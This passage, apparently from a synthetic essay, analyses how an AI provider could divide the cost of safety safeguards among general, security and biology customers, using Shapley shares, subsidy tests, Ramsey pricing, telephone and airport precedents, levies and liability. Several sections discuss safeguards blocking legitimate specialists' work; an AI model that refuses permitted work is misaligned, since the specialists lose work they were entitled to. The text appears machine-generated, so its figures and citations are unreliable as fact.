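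Safeguards could violate the same condition. Suppose that offering all three services together creates a new danger, such as an agent that can both design a pathogen and break into a laboratory's ordering system, and that guarding against it raises the total cost from $14 million to $16 million. The pairs can pay at most $9 million, $10 million and $12 million, which add up to $31 million. Each group belongs to two pairs, so the three groups together can pay at most half of that, $15.5 million, and no set of charges can cover the $16 million and pass every test.

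Shapley shares also depend on how the provider divides users into groups. If it splits general chat into students and offices, four groups share the $2 million platform instead of three. General users then pay $3 million in total instead of $2.67 million, although no cost has changed. A provider could shift the burden this way while appearing to follow a neutral formula, so it should set the groups before it calculates the shares.

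### Estimating the costs

A provider would start by listing its safeguards and recording which groups need each one. It could measure computing use with the matched comparisons described earlier and take staff costs from time records. Imagining the service without a group is harder, because nobody can observe that service.

A provider that turned away all life scientists would still have to recognise dangerous biology questions from general users in order to refuse them. The example treats the biology classifier as a cost of serving life scientists. If the classifier accounts for $3 million of C's $5 million and the provider would run it anyway, that $3 million belongs with the costs that all three groups share.

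| Group | Limits, classifier charged to C | Limits, classifier shared | Shapley share, classifier charged to C | Shapley share, classifier shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 to 4 | 2 to 7 | 2.67 | 3.67 |
| B | 4 to 7 | 4 to 10 | 5.17 | 6.17 |
| C | 5 to 8 | 2 to 8 | 6.17 | 4.17 |

The equal split of 4.67 now passes every test, including those for pairs, even though we have changed only the assumption about what the provider would have done. In general, the more cost the groups share, the wider the limits and the fewer sets of charges the tests can rule out.

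Charging by traffic still fails the test, because general users pay $12.6 million and their limit is now $7 million. It would pass only if serving the specialists added no more than $1.4 million to the total cost. That is possible if the provider would run both specialist classifiers anyway and the specialists add only vetting and a little review. So whether a uniform token price makes general users subsidise specialists depends mostly on which safeguards the provider would keep if the specialists left.

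Training the main model raises a similar problem. One round of safety training teaches the model to handle chat, security and biology, and there may be no meaningful way to say how much of its cost each group caused. Sidak distinguishes the full cost of adding a service from the cost a firm would save by dropping it, and argues for using the full cost. The two differ when the provider has already spent some of the money. If $1.5 million of the life scientists' $5 million is the yearly share of a past effort to build training data, dropping them would save only $3.5 million. A charge of $4 million would then pass a test based on savings but fail one based on the full cost.

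Even the computing bill is hard to divide when groups share chips. A chip handles many requests in one batch and reads the model's weights once for all of them at each step. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*, found that this shared work took between 11% and 90% of the energy, depending on the workload. They compared each request's Shapley share with a split by tokens that weighted output five times as heavily as input. In one batch of eight, the token split assigned 356 joules to a request with a long prompt and a short answer, while its Shapley share was 127 joules. Splitting the bill by tokens could therefore overcharge a group that pastes in long documents and asks for short answers.

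*Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026) proves that no charge per request can add up across requests, ignore other customers' traffic and match the true cost all at once. Suppose reading the weights costs W at each step and each request adds K. Generating T tokens for each of n requests costs T × (W + nK) if they run together and n × T × (W + K) if they run one at a time. The requests are the same in both cases, so a charge that ignores other traffic gives the same total, which must be wrong in at least one of them.

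A customer's share of the bill can depend heavily on how usage is metered. In *Who Pays for the KV Cache?*, Urista (2026) ran four customers' simulated traffic on one server. The customer that sent long retrieved documents was assigned a share of the bill 12 to 14 percentage points higher when usage was measured in tokens than when it was measured by dividing up the server's time. On a shared computing bill of $5 million, that difference is $600,000 to $700,000. Urista concludes that "neither meter is a ground truth".

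A provider can exploit this uncertainty to get the result it wants. Sidak describes how the US Postal Service could pass both tests while letter customers subsidised its parcels. If it understates what parcels add to its costs, the minimum that parcel customers must pay falls. The missing cost is then attributed to letters, which raises the maximum that letter customers may pay. An AI company eager to win security firms as customers could do the same by recording the cost of its cyber reviewers as a general platform cost.

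Outside scrutiny helps, but it can be expensive and inconclusive. Sidak cites two studies, done for the postal regulator, of how far the Postal Service's method understated incremental costs. One estimated the gap at perhaps less than 3% of variable cost, and the other at 21–22% of total cost. In American rail disputes, customers have to design a hypothetical railway to prove what stand-alone service would cost. Pittman reports that the two sides have argued over whether its trains should wait 30 or 90 minutes at an interchange. The legal costs Pittman reports for customers, nearly $5 million a case, are more than a third of the overhead in the example.

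It takes less work to test the charges under a low and a high estimate of each disputed cost and to act only on results that hold under both. Berg and Weisman, writing about telephone costs, similarly prefer a rough estimate of the right number to a precise calculation of the wrong one.

### Outsiders and misusers

Young opens his book by asking how the beneficiaries of an enterprise should share its common costs. A dam's beneficiaries are the people who use its water, power and flood protection. But a safeguard against biological weapons mainly protects people who don't use the model. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists catastrophic risk among AI's possible externalities.

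If the provider adds outsiders to the example as a fourth group, the tests give the strange result that customers subsidize them. Suppose customers would choose only $3 million of safeguards for their own protection. Protecting outsiders then has an incremental cost of $11 million. Outsiders pay none of it, so by the tests they receive an $11 million subsidy.

That conclusion makes sense only if outsiders have no right to be safe from the service. If they do have that right, the $11 million is part of the cost of operating responsibly, like a factory's filters, and the customers and owners should share it. The example with three groups depends on this right, since it counts the safeguards as necessary for any service, however small, but the tests can't establish that the right exists.

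These tests also deal poorly with people who misuse the service. Without any misusers, the provider could drop nearly all of its safeguards, so by incremental cost they should pay nearly the whole $14 million. In practice, they are hard to identify and can pay very little. If the provider charged 1.6 cents for each of 1,000 dangerous requests a year, as Anthropic does for some refusals, it would collect $16.

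Customers who resemble the misusers therefore pay the cost. The $4 million attributed to software security is largely the cost of telling defenders from attackers, and many of those attackers may hold ordinary chat accounts. Security customers "cause" this cost in the narrow sense that it would fall if they left, but they have done nothing to create the danger.

### Counting lost access as a payment

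Specialists also lose some access, which the calculations so far leave out. Suppose the provider charges the Shapley shares and its safeguards also cause lost work worth $0.5 million a year in software security and $1 million in life sciences. The total burden is then $15.5 million, of which $14 million is paid in money.

The effect on the tests depends on whether the specialists would still have these losses on a service of their own. Suppose that service could vet every customer and would block almost none of their work. The losses then arise only because the specialists share a service with the general public. Serving B and C alone would still cost $12 million, so general users now add $3.5 million to the total instead of $2 million.

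| Groups | Money paid | Lost access | Total burden | Incremental cost | Stand-alone cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.67 | 0 | 2.67 | 3.5 | 4 |
| B and C | 11.33 | 1.5 | 12.83 | 11.5 | 12 |

When lost access is included, charges that passed every test in money fail. The specialists bear $0.83 million more than they would by themselves, and general users pay $0.83 million too little. The provider could correct this by charging general users $3.75 million, software security $4.75 million and life sciences $5.5 million. Those charges pass for every group and pair with lost access included.

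But if a separate service would block just as much of the specialists' work, the lost access is part of the cost of serving them. It then raises their limits as much as their burden, so the Shapley shares still pass. Which case applies depends on why the provider blocks the work. Anthropic's broad biology block at Fable 5's launch sped up the release for everyone else, so much of the specialists' early loss probably came from sharing a service with the public.

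Serving general users and specialists separately would cost $4 million + $12 million = $16 million, which is $2 million more than serving them together. If specialists lose work worth more than $2 million under the shared service, and a separate one would avoid that loss, no set of charges can pass the tests and the provider should give specialists their own service.

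## Choosing how to charge, and whether the charge survives competition

Many different charges usually pass the subsidy tests. To choose a rule, a provider or regulator also has to know how it would change customers' behaviour and whether the customers who pay most could leave.

### Seven ways to charge

| Rule | Who pays | Incentive | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform mark-up | All customers, in proportion to spending | Little reason for anyone to change risky habits | Low-risk customers pay for safeguards they don't need |
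| Charge by usage | All customers, per token or request | Shorter prompts and fewer wasted requests | Heavy harmless use pays for rare dangerous use |
| Charge by risk category | Customers in fields that need extra safeguards | Apply for vetting, or disguise the question | Honest specialists pay because they resemble misusers |
| Ramsey pricing | Customers with few alternatives | Total use changes as little as possible | Captive customers carry most of the cost |
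| Visible safety fee | Whoever would have paid through the price | Buyers compare fees, and providers try to cut them | Safety looks like an optional extra |
| Industry levy | All providers, then their customers | No firm gains by refusing to contribute | A firm pays the same whether its own safeguards are good or bad |
| Public funding | Taxpayers | More safeguards that protect outsiders | Firms that create a risk don't pay to control it |

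A uniform percentage and a charge by usage give similar results unless some customers buy more expensive models. In the earlier example with a $14 million safety bill, if specialists send 10% of the traffic but account for 20% of spending, general users pay $11.2 million under a uniform percentage and $12.6 million under a charge by usage. Charging by usage suits the computing cost of screening, which grows with the amount of text, but not the salaries of people who review cyber alerts.

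A surcharge on biology questions would match costs more closely, but it would give virologists a reason to make their questions look ordinary. The classifier would then miss more of the questions it should examine. A yearly fee for a vetted account avoids this problem, though small laboratories would find it harder to afford than large ones.

A separate fee shows customers what they are paying for without changing who bears the cost. Brooks, Galle and Maher (2018) argue in *Cross-Subsidies* that a hidden charge can be more efficient, since people change their behaviour less in response to a cost they don't notice. But customers can't challenge a hidden charge.

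Brooks and colleagues also explain why economists usually prefer general taxes to charges on a narrow group. The harm a tax does by changing behaviour grows faster than its rate, so raising $100 from one person does about twice as much harm as raising $50 from each of two. Public funding also suits safeguards that mainly protect people who never use the service. But a provider that pays nothing for its safeguards has a weaker incentive to build a less dangerous product.

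### Ramsey pricing

In 1927, the mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how a government could raise a given sum through taxes on goods while doing the least harm to buyers. The economist Marcel Boiteux later applied the idea to public monopolies that have to cover a shared cost.

Let c be the cost of supplying one more unit to a group of customers, p the price they pay, q the amount they buy and ε their elasticity of demand. If the provider raises the price by a small amount dp, customers lose q × dp. The provider gains the same amount, less the profit on sales it no longer makes. Sales fall by ε × q × dp/p, and each lost sale would have earned p − c, so the provider's net gain is

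q × dp × (1 − ε × (p − c)/p)

Dividing the customers' loss by this gain shows what each extra dollar costs them:

1 ÷ (1 − ε × (p − c)/p)

If that figure is higher for one group than for another, the provider can lower the first group's price, raise the second's, and collect the same money with less total harm. It runs out of such improvements when ε × (p − c)/p equals the same number, k, for every group. Rearranging gives Ramsey's rule:

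(p − c)/p = k/ε

The more money the provider needs, the larger k is. This version of the rule assumes that one group's price doesn't affect another group's demand.

Suppose a unit costs $10 to supply and k is 0.05. A captive group with an elasticity of 0.5 pays 10 ÷ (1 − 0.1), or $11.11. A group with an elasticity of 2 pays 10 ÷ (1 − 0.025), or $10.26. The next table compares these prices with a single price that raises the same total, assuming that each group would buy a million units at $10 and that its elasticity stays constant.

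| | Ramsey prices | One price for both |
|---|---|---|
| Price for the captive group | $11.11 | $10.71 |
| Price for the other group | $10.26 | $10.71 |
| Raised from the captive group | $1,054,000 | $682,000 |
| Raised from the other group | $244,000 | $616,000 |
| Value lost because people buy less | $34,000 | $55,000 |

Ramsey pricing is more efficient because it puts most of the charge on people who will keep buying anyway. But here it prevents only $21,000 of waste, and the captive group pays $372,000 more than under a single price. Doubling the mark-ups would roughly quadruple the saving but double the extra payment, so the case for Ramsey pricing is stronger when safeguards are expensive. For an overhead of a few per cent, the gain is probably too small to justify charging the captive group more.

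Customers may be captive for reasons unrelated to wealth or risk. A clinic whose records software works with only one model would keep paying after a price increase because replacing the software would cost more. Berg and Weisman (1991) warn in *Costing Principles in the Telecommunications Industry* that customers with few substitutes "may be precisely the ones regulators most want to protect".

### When cost recovery rewards overspending

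A rule that guarantees a provider can recover its costs also weakens its incentive to reduce them. Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its classifiers from 23.7% to about 1%. If it had been able to bill customers for whatever it spent, the savings would have gone to them.

The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson identified a worse problem in 1962. Regulators often let a utility earn a set percentage on its capital. If that percentage is higher than the cost of raising the money, the utility makes more profit by owning more equipment. Suppose a regulator allows a 10% return on safety equipment and capital costs 8%. A screening system with $20 million of chips earns the provider $400,000 a year above its cost of capital, while one with $2 million of chips earns $40,000, so the provider has a reason to choose the more expensive system even if both work equally well.

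*Open Entry and Cross-Subsidization in Regulated Markets* (Baseman 1981) reports that Averch and Johnson also showed that such a firm can profit from entering a market where it doesn't cover its incremental costs. The new equipment increases the capital on which the firm may earn a return, and its monopoly customers make up the loss. An AI provider under the same rule could serve security firms at a loss, because serving them requires more monitoring equipment, and recover the money from general users.

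No regulator sets AI prices this way, so the effect is a risk only if a government decides to guarantee safety costs. The government could instead set an allowance in advance, based on the cost of an efficient system, and let the provider keep whatever it saves. The allowance would have to depend on a tested detection rate, because otherwise the easiest way to save money would be to weaken the safeguard.

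### Airport landing fees

A runway has to be long enough for the largest aircraft that use it, and smaller aircraft can then use it at no extra construction cost. *Airport Problems* (2014), a survey of research on sharing such costs, defines the general case as a facility that, once it serves the user with the greatest need, can serve users with lesser needs at no extra cost.

Littlechild and Thompson (1977), in *Aircraft Landing Fees*, treated aircraft types as members of a club that shares a runway, and used game theory to look for fair and efficient fees to divide its cost. Earlier work had concentrated on congestion, which was negligible at most airports. According to *Airport problem*, a SciSpace page of research abstracts, they applied the model to investment and pricing at Birmingham Airport in 1968–69.

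One simple rule divides the runway into sections and splits the cost of each section among the landings that need it. The figures below are invented.

| Part of the runway | Yearly cost | Landings that need it | Cost per landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stretch, enough for small aircraft | $2 million | 20,000 | $100 |
| Extension for medium aircraft | $1 million | 10,000 | $100 |
| Extension for large aircraft | $1.6 million | 4,000 | $400 |

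A small aircraft pays $100, a medium one $200 and a large one $600. Littlechild and Owen proved in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* (1973) that a simple rule already proposed for landing charges gives exactly the Shapley value.

A flat fee would be $230 per landing. Owners of small aircraft would pay $2.3 million in total, but they could build their own strip for $2 million. If they left, the airport would save nothing on construction because large aircraft would still need the whole runway. Owners of large aircraft would then have to pay the full $4.6 million for the other 10,000 landings, an average of $460 each.

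The same rule would work for safeguards that build on each other. All customers might need logging, those whose agents take actions might also need action monitoring, and those whose agents control industrial equipment might need a human reviewer as well. Each customer would share the cost of every safeguard they need.

The rule fits biology and cyber classifiers less neatly, because neither does the other's job. AI providers also have to guess a user's intentions, whereas an airport can check an aircraft's size. And unlike a longer runway, which does no harm to small aircraft, a stricter safeguard can block harmless requests from people who never needed that safeguard.

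### How rivals undermined telephone subsidies

Regulated companies often supply some services at a loss and pay for them out of profits on others. Posner (1971), in *Taxation by Regulation*, noted that regulators allowed this to continue, sometimes indefinitely, which made little sense if their purpose was to imitate competition or to protect the companies from it. He explained this by arguing that regulation is also a way to tax some customers to subsidise others.

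Such a tax is hard to collect if the customers who pay it can go elsewhere. Brooks and colleagues describe the usual presumption that a cross-subsidy will quickly disappear unless regulation or a market failure keeps it in place. Chakravorti and Spiegel write that Posner's view explains why regulators protect monopolies from rivals, since a rival could take the overcharged customers whose payments fund the subsidy.

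American telephone service is the best-documented case. *Taxation by Telecommunications Regulation* (Hausman, 1998) describes how profits on long-distance calls subsidised local residential service through transfers within AT&T. Rivals such as MCI, which had no local networks to support, had begun to sell long-distance calls too. When AT&T broke up in 1984, the internal transfers ended, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required long-distance companies to pay local ones an access fee of about 17.3 cents a minute. The subsidy could continue because the rivals now also paid towards it.

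The access fee raised the price of long-distance calls, so people made fewer of them. The elasticity of demand for these calls was about 0.7, compared with 0.005 for having a telephone line. Ramsey's rule would therefore have set a percentage mark-up on local service 140 times as large as the one on long-distance calls. Hausman explains that regulators rejected that approach, probably because most of the burden would have fallen on the service they were subsidising most.

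The FCC moved partway, introducing a fixed monthly charge that reached $3.50 per household line, and access fees fell to about 9.5 cents a minute. A consumer group predicted that six million households would give up their telephones. Hausman and two colleagues estimated that the new charges instead led about 450,000 more households to have a telephone, because cheaper long-distance calls made it more worth having. Protecting captive customers from a fixed charge can therefore hurt them if it makes something else they buy more expensive.

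The FCC nevertheless used long-distance fees to fund most of a programme, begun in the 1990s, that gave schools and libraries cheaper internet access. Hausman estimated that each extra dollar raised this way cost the economy another $1.25 in lost value, compared with 26 to 41 cents per dollar for general taxes in the studies he cited. Raising the monthly line charge by about $1.50 would have paid for the programme with almost no loss. He did not measure the programme's benefits.

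Congress had changed the broader system in 1996 by replacing hidden cross-subsidies with explicit support meant to treat competitors equally, according to *Supreme Court Declares Universal Service Fund Constitutional Reversing Fifth Circuit Opinion*, by the law firm Wiley. The Universal Service Fund now spends about $9 billion a year. Telephone companies pay into it and typically add a surcharge to customers' bills, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Preserves Federal Universal Service Program* (2025) explains.

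The Supreme Court upheld the funding arrangement for the FCC's Universal Service Fund in June 2025. Hogan Lovells' *US Supreme Court upholds FCC's Universal Service Fund framework* reports that three dissenting justices agreed with the challengers that the contributions are a tax. An AI levy could face the same objection if Congress let an agency decide how much to collect.

### What happens when AI customers can leave

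Suppose the provider with the $14 million safety bill answers a billion requests a year and recovers the money through a flat charge on each request. Each request costs 5 cents to serve, and the charge for safeguards adds 1.4 cents. General users send 900 million of those requests. A rival that served only general users could give them the same safeguards for 0.44 cents per request and undercut the provider by 15%. A company hosting an equally good open-weight model without safeguards could undercut the provider by 22%.

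If all the general users left, the provider would still need $12 million for the specialists' safeguards. That is 12 cents for each of the remaining 100 million requests, so the price of a request would rise from 6.4 cents to 17. Some specialists would then leave too, and the price would rise again for those who stayed. Berg and Weisman describe the same problem in telephone service, where entrants could take high-volume urban customers if regulators made the established company charge everyone an average price.

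Customers who can't leave have less protection. Baseman gives the example of a company with a monopoly in one market and rivals in another. Separate firms could serve the two markets for $40 each, or $80 in total. The company spends $90 to serve both, $50 on shared inputs and $20 on each market. Because serving the competitive market adds only $20 to its costs, it can charge slightly less than $40 there, undercut every rival and still pass the incremental-cost test. Its captive customers then pay more than $50 for a service that a separate firm could supply for $40.

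An AI provider could do something similar to businesses that have built their software around its model and would find it expensive to switch. Opening a captive market to rivals would normally stop this, but Baseman cites work by the economists John Panzar and Robert Willig showing that new entrants can also break up a monopoly that is the cheapest supplier. Losing customers to a rival is therefore a reason to check whether a provider is overcharging, but doesn't prove that it is.

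### Is a 1% overhead too small to matter?

The 15% gap in the example comes from making general users pay for expensive specialist safeguards. Light screening adds 0.05 cents, or 1%, to a five-cent request, and few businesses would rewrite their software to save that much. If computing were the only cost, competition would put little pressure on a safeguard as efficient as Anthropic's.

Lost access gives customers a better reason to leave. A scientist who loses $1,000 a year to diverted requests, as in the laboratory example, would avoid that loss by switching to a service that answered them properly. If the scientist's yearly bill is $500, the loss is equivalent to a 200% price increase. The specialists whom a safeguard blocks most often are therefore the most likely to switch, even if the average customer barely notices it.

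Delays can also cost more than computing. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and that it waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on more capable ones. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) puts the training delay at six weeks and adds that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule.

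Suppose a better model would add $20 million a year to the invented service's profits. A six-week delay would cost the service $2.3 million, more than it would spend on computing for light screening in four years. Training delays count as alignment tax, not safety overhead, but a competitor that skips both gains an advantage from each. If every provider waited equally long, none would lose customers to a faster rival, and users would bear most of the loss because they would have to wait for a better model.

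Anthropic's success is evidence that customers will tolerate a lot of safety overhead. Karpf observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026) that the company was winning the commercial race and had made a profit two quarters in a row. Three months earlier, it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. A company with the best model can probably survive overhead that would ruin a rival with an ordinary one.

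Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can improve safety. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. He acknowledges that a commercial race to the bottom is also "very real" and that his approach works better for a company in the lead. Recruits and customers can reward only the practices they see, so this pressure is likely to improve published policies more than the quality of a hidden classifier.

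### Making every provider meet the same duties

In the same essay, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation on frontier models, the most capable ones. As Stanton describes them, they would require:

- a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents;
- testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, with government power to block a model's training, internal use or release;
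- evaluators inside each company with roughly the access of an employee;
- a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, such as a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build later ones;
- limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

VandeHei and Allen say the proposed waiting period is 60 to 90 days. Amodei argues for compulsion on the grounds that a single defecting company can endanger the public even if all the others behave safely.

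Common duties are also a way to share costs, because they remove the price advantage a firm would get from skipping them. They also shift more of the cost to customers. With the elasticities used earlier, customers bear about 9% of a per-request cost that only one provider faces, but 75% of one that all providers face. A company that already runs expensive safeguards would therefore gain from a law that made its rivals run them, since all of them could then raise prices.

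David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. VandeHei and Allen quote his objection that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that makers of small custom models cannot. If compliance costs $5 million a year, it takes 0.1% of revenue at a company with $5 billion in sales and half at one with $10 million. Such a rule could reduce competition, and the surviving firms' customers would then pay higher prices.

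The cost raised in the objection is real, but it doesn't show why Amodei made the proposal or whether the duties are worth having. A rule can help a large company and still prevent more harm than it costs. In *Theories of Economic Regulation*, Posner (1974) judged the economists' version of capture theory the most promising of several, but pointed out significant weaknesses in both the theory and the evidence for it.

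How far the objection applies depends on which models the law covers. Amodei's proposal concerns frontier models, and Lawfare notes that he had earlier argued for sparing smaller companies that don't work at the frontier. Under such a law, a firm that adapts a small model to sort invoices would have no new duties, but a start-up that wanted to train a frontier model would have all of them.

An exemption for small companies creates its own gap. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and customise until few guardrails remain. If a small firm's model can help with the same attack as a large firm's, exempting it lets both attackers and overcharged customers switch to it. A threshold based on what a model can do would leave a smaller gap than one based on company size, though someone would have to pay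 for testing the models.

### A levy or liability

A levy could pay for those tests. If each company contributed 0.1% of its revenue, the company with $5 billion in sales would pay $5 million and the one with $10 million would pay $10,000. The money could fund evaluators, shared classifiers and free screening for small developers, so that a start-up would not have to provide all of these itself. This answers most of Sacks's objection about fixed costs, but a fund can't remove burdens such as waiting periods.

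A levy works best for funding things that many providers can share. It gives a company no reason to improve its own safeguards, because the company pays the same either way. It also misses developers who give their models away and earn no revenue from them. A government could instead collect from the companies that host open-weight models, but it could not easily collect from people who run them on their own computers.

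Liability gives each company a reason to prevent harm but lets it choose how. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for putting the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose a hosting firm lets an AI agent delete customers' websites without asking for confirmation. The firm could add a confirmation step for perhaps $2,000, while the model's provider would have to monitor deletions by all its customers' agents, so the hosting firm should pay for a wrongful deletion. If someone uses a public chatbot to design a pathogen, the provider is much better placed to prevent the harm than anyone except the attacker.

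That principle can also justify duties for more than one party. It might cost least for a provider to detect dangerous biology questions and for a DNA-synthesis company to check orders for dangerous sequences. Making only one of them liable could leave the other with too little reason to act.

Liability is much weaker against catastrophes. A company worth $50 billion can't pay for $1 trillion of damage, and the victims may be unable to prove which model the attacker used. Compulsory insurance would increase the money available to victims. Brooks and colleagues recount Calabresi's view that insurers and reinsurers can spread losses widely without a tax. But insurers would have to price a risk for which the middle half of forecasts spans a factor of 200, and many would probably cap payouts. Legal duties suit these risks better because they apply before the harm occurs.

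Even under liability, some customers pay for others. Brooks and colleagues explain that a manufacturer recovers the cost of lawsuits through its prices, so buyers who face little danger help compensate those who face more. New Zealand avoids this by having the government compensate accident victims directly. Applied to AI, that approach would spread the cost much more widely, but unless the government recovered the money from providers, it would remove the incentive that liability is meant to create.

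### Where the comparison with a monopoly fails

Telephone regulators could make long-distance companies pay because their calls had to pass through local networks. An open-weight model needs no such connection, so once someone has downloaded a copy, neither its developer nor a regulator can add a fee to each request or shut the copy off for non-payment. If a levy on AI services becomes expensive, some customers will therefore leave those services and stop paying it, most likely those with the skill to run a model themselves.

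In some respects, an AI provider has more freedom to set prices than a telephone company had. Long-distance calls were much the same whoever carried them, but models differ in ability, so the provider of the best one can overcharge customers without losing them until a rival catches up. AI providers can also change their prices without a regulator's approval, so Faulhaber's tests describe their charges but don't restrict them.

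AI costs also change much faster than those of an airport, which can base landing fees on a runway that will last for decades. A safety charge based on the computing needs of Anthropic's first classifiers would have been more than 20 times too high for the system that replaced them. Any formula written into law would need frequent revision, or providers would collect money for costs they no longer had.

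The largest difference is what happens after a customer leaves. When a caller switched to a long-distance company that paid nothing towards local service, the subsidy lost money. Harmless AI users who move to an unguarded model also take away money that helped pay for the safeguard, but the public is no less safe. When dangerous users move, the provider loses little revenue, but its safeguard can no longer stop them.
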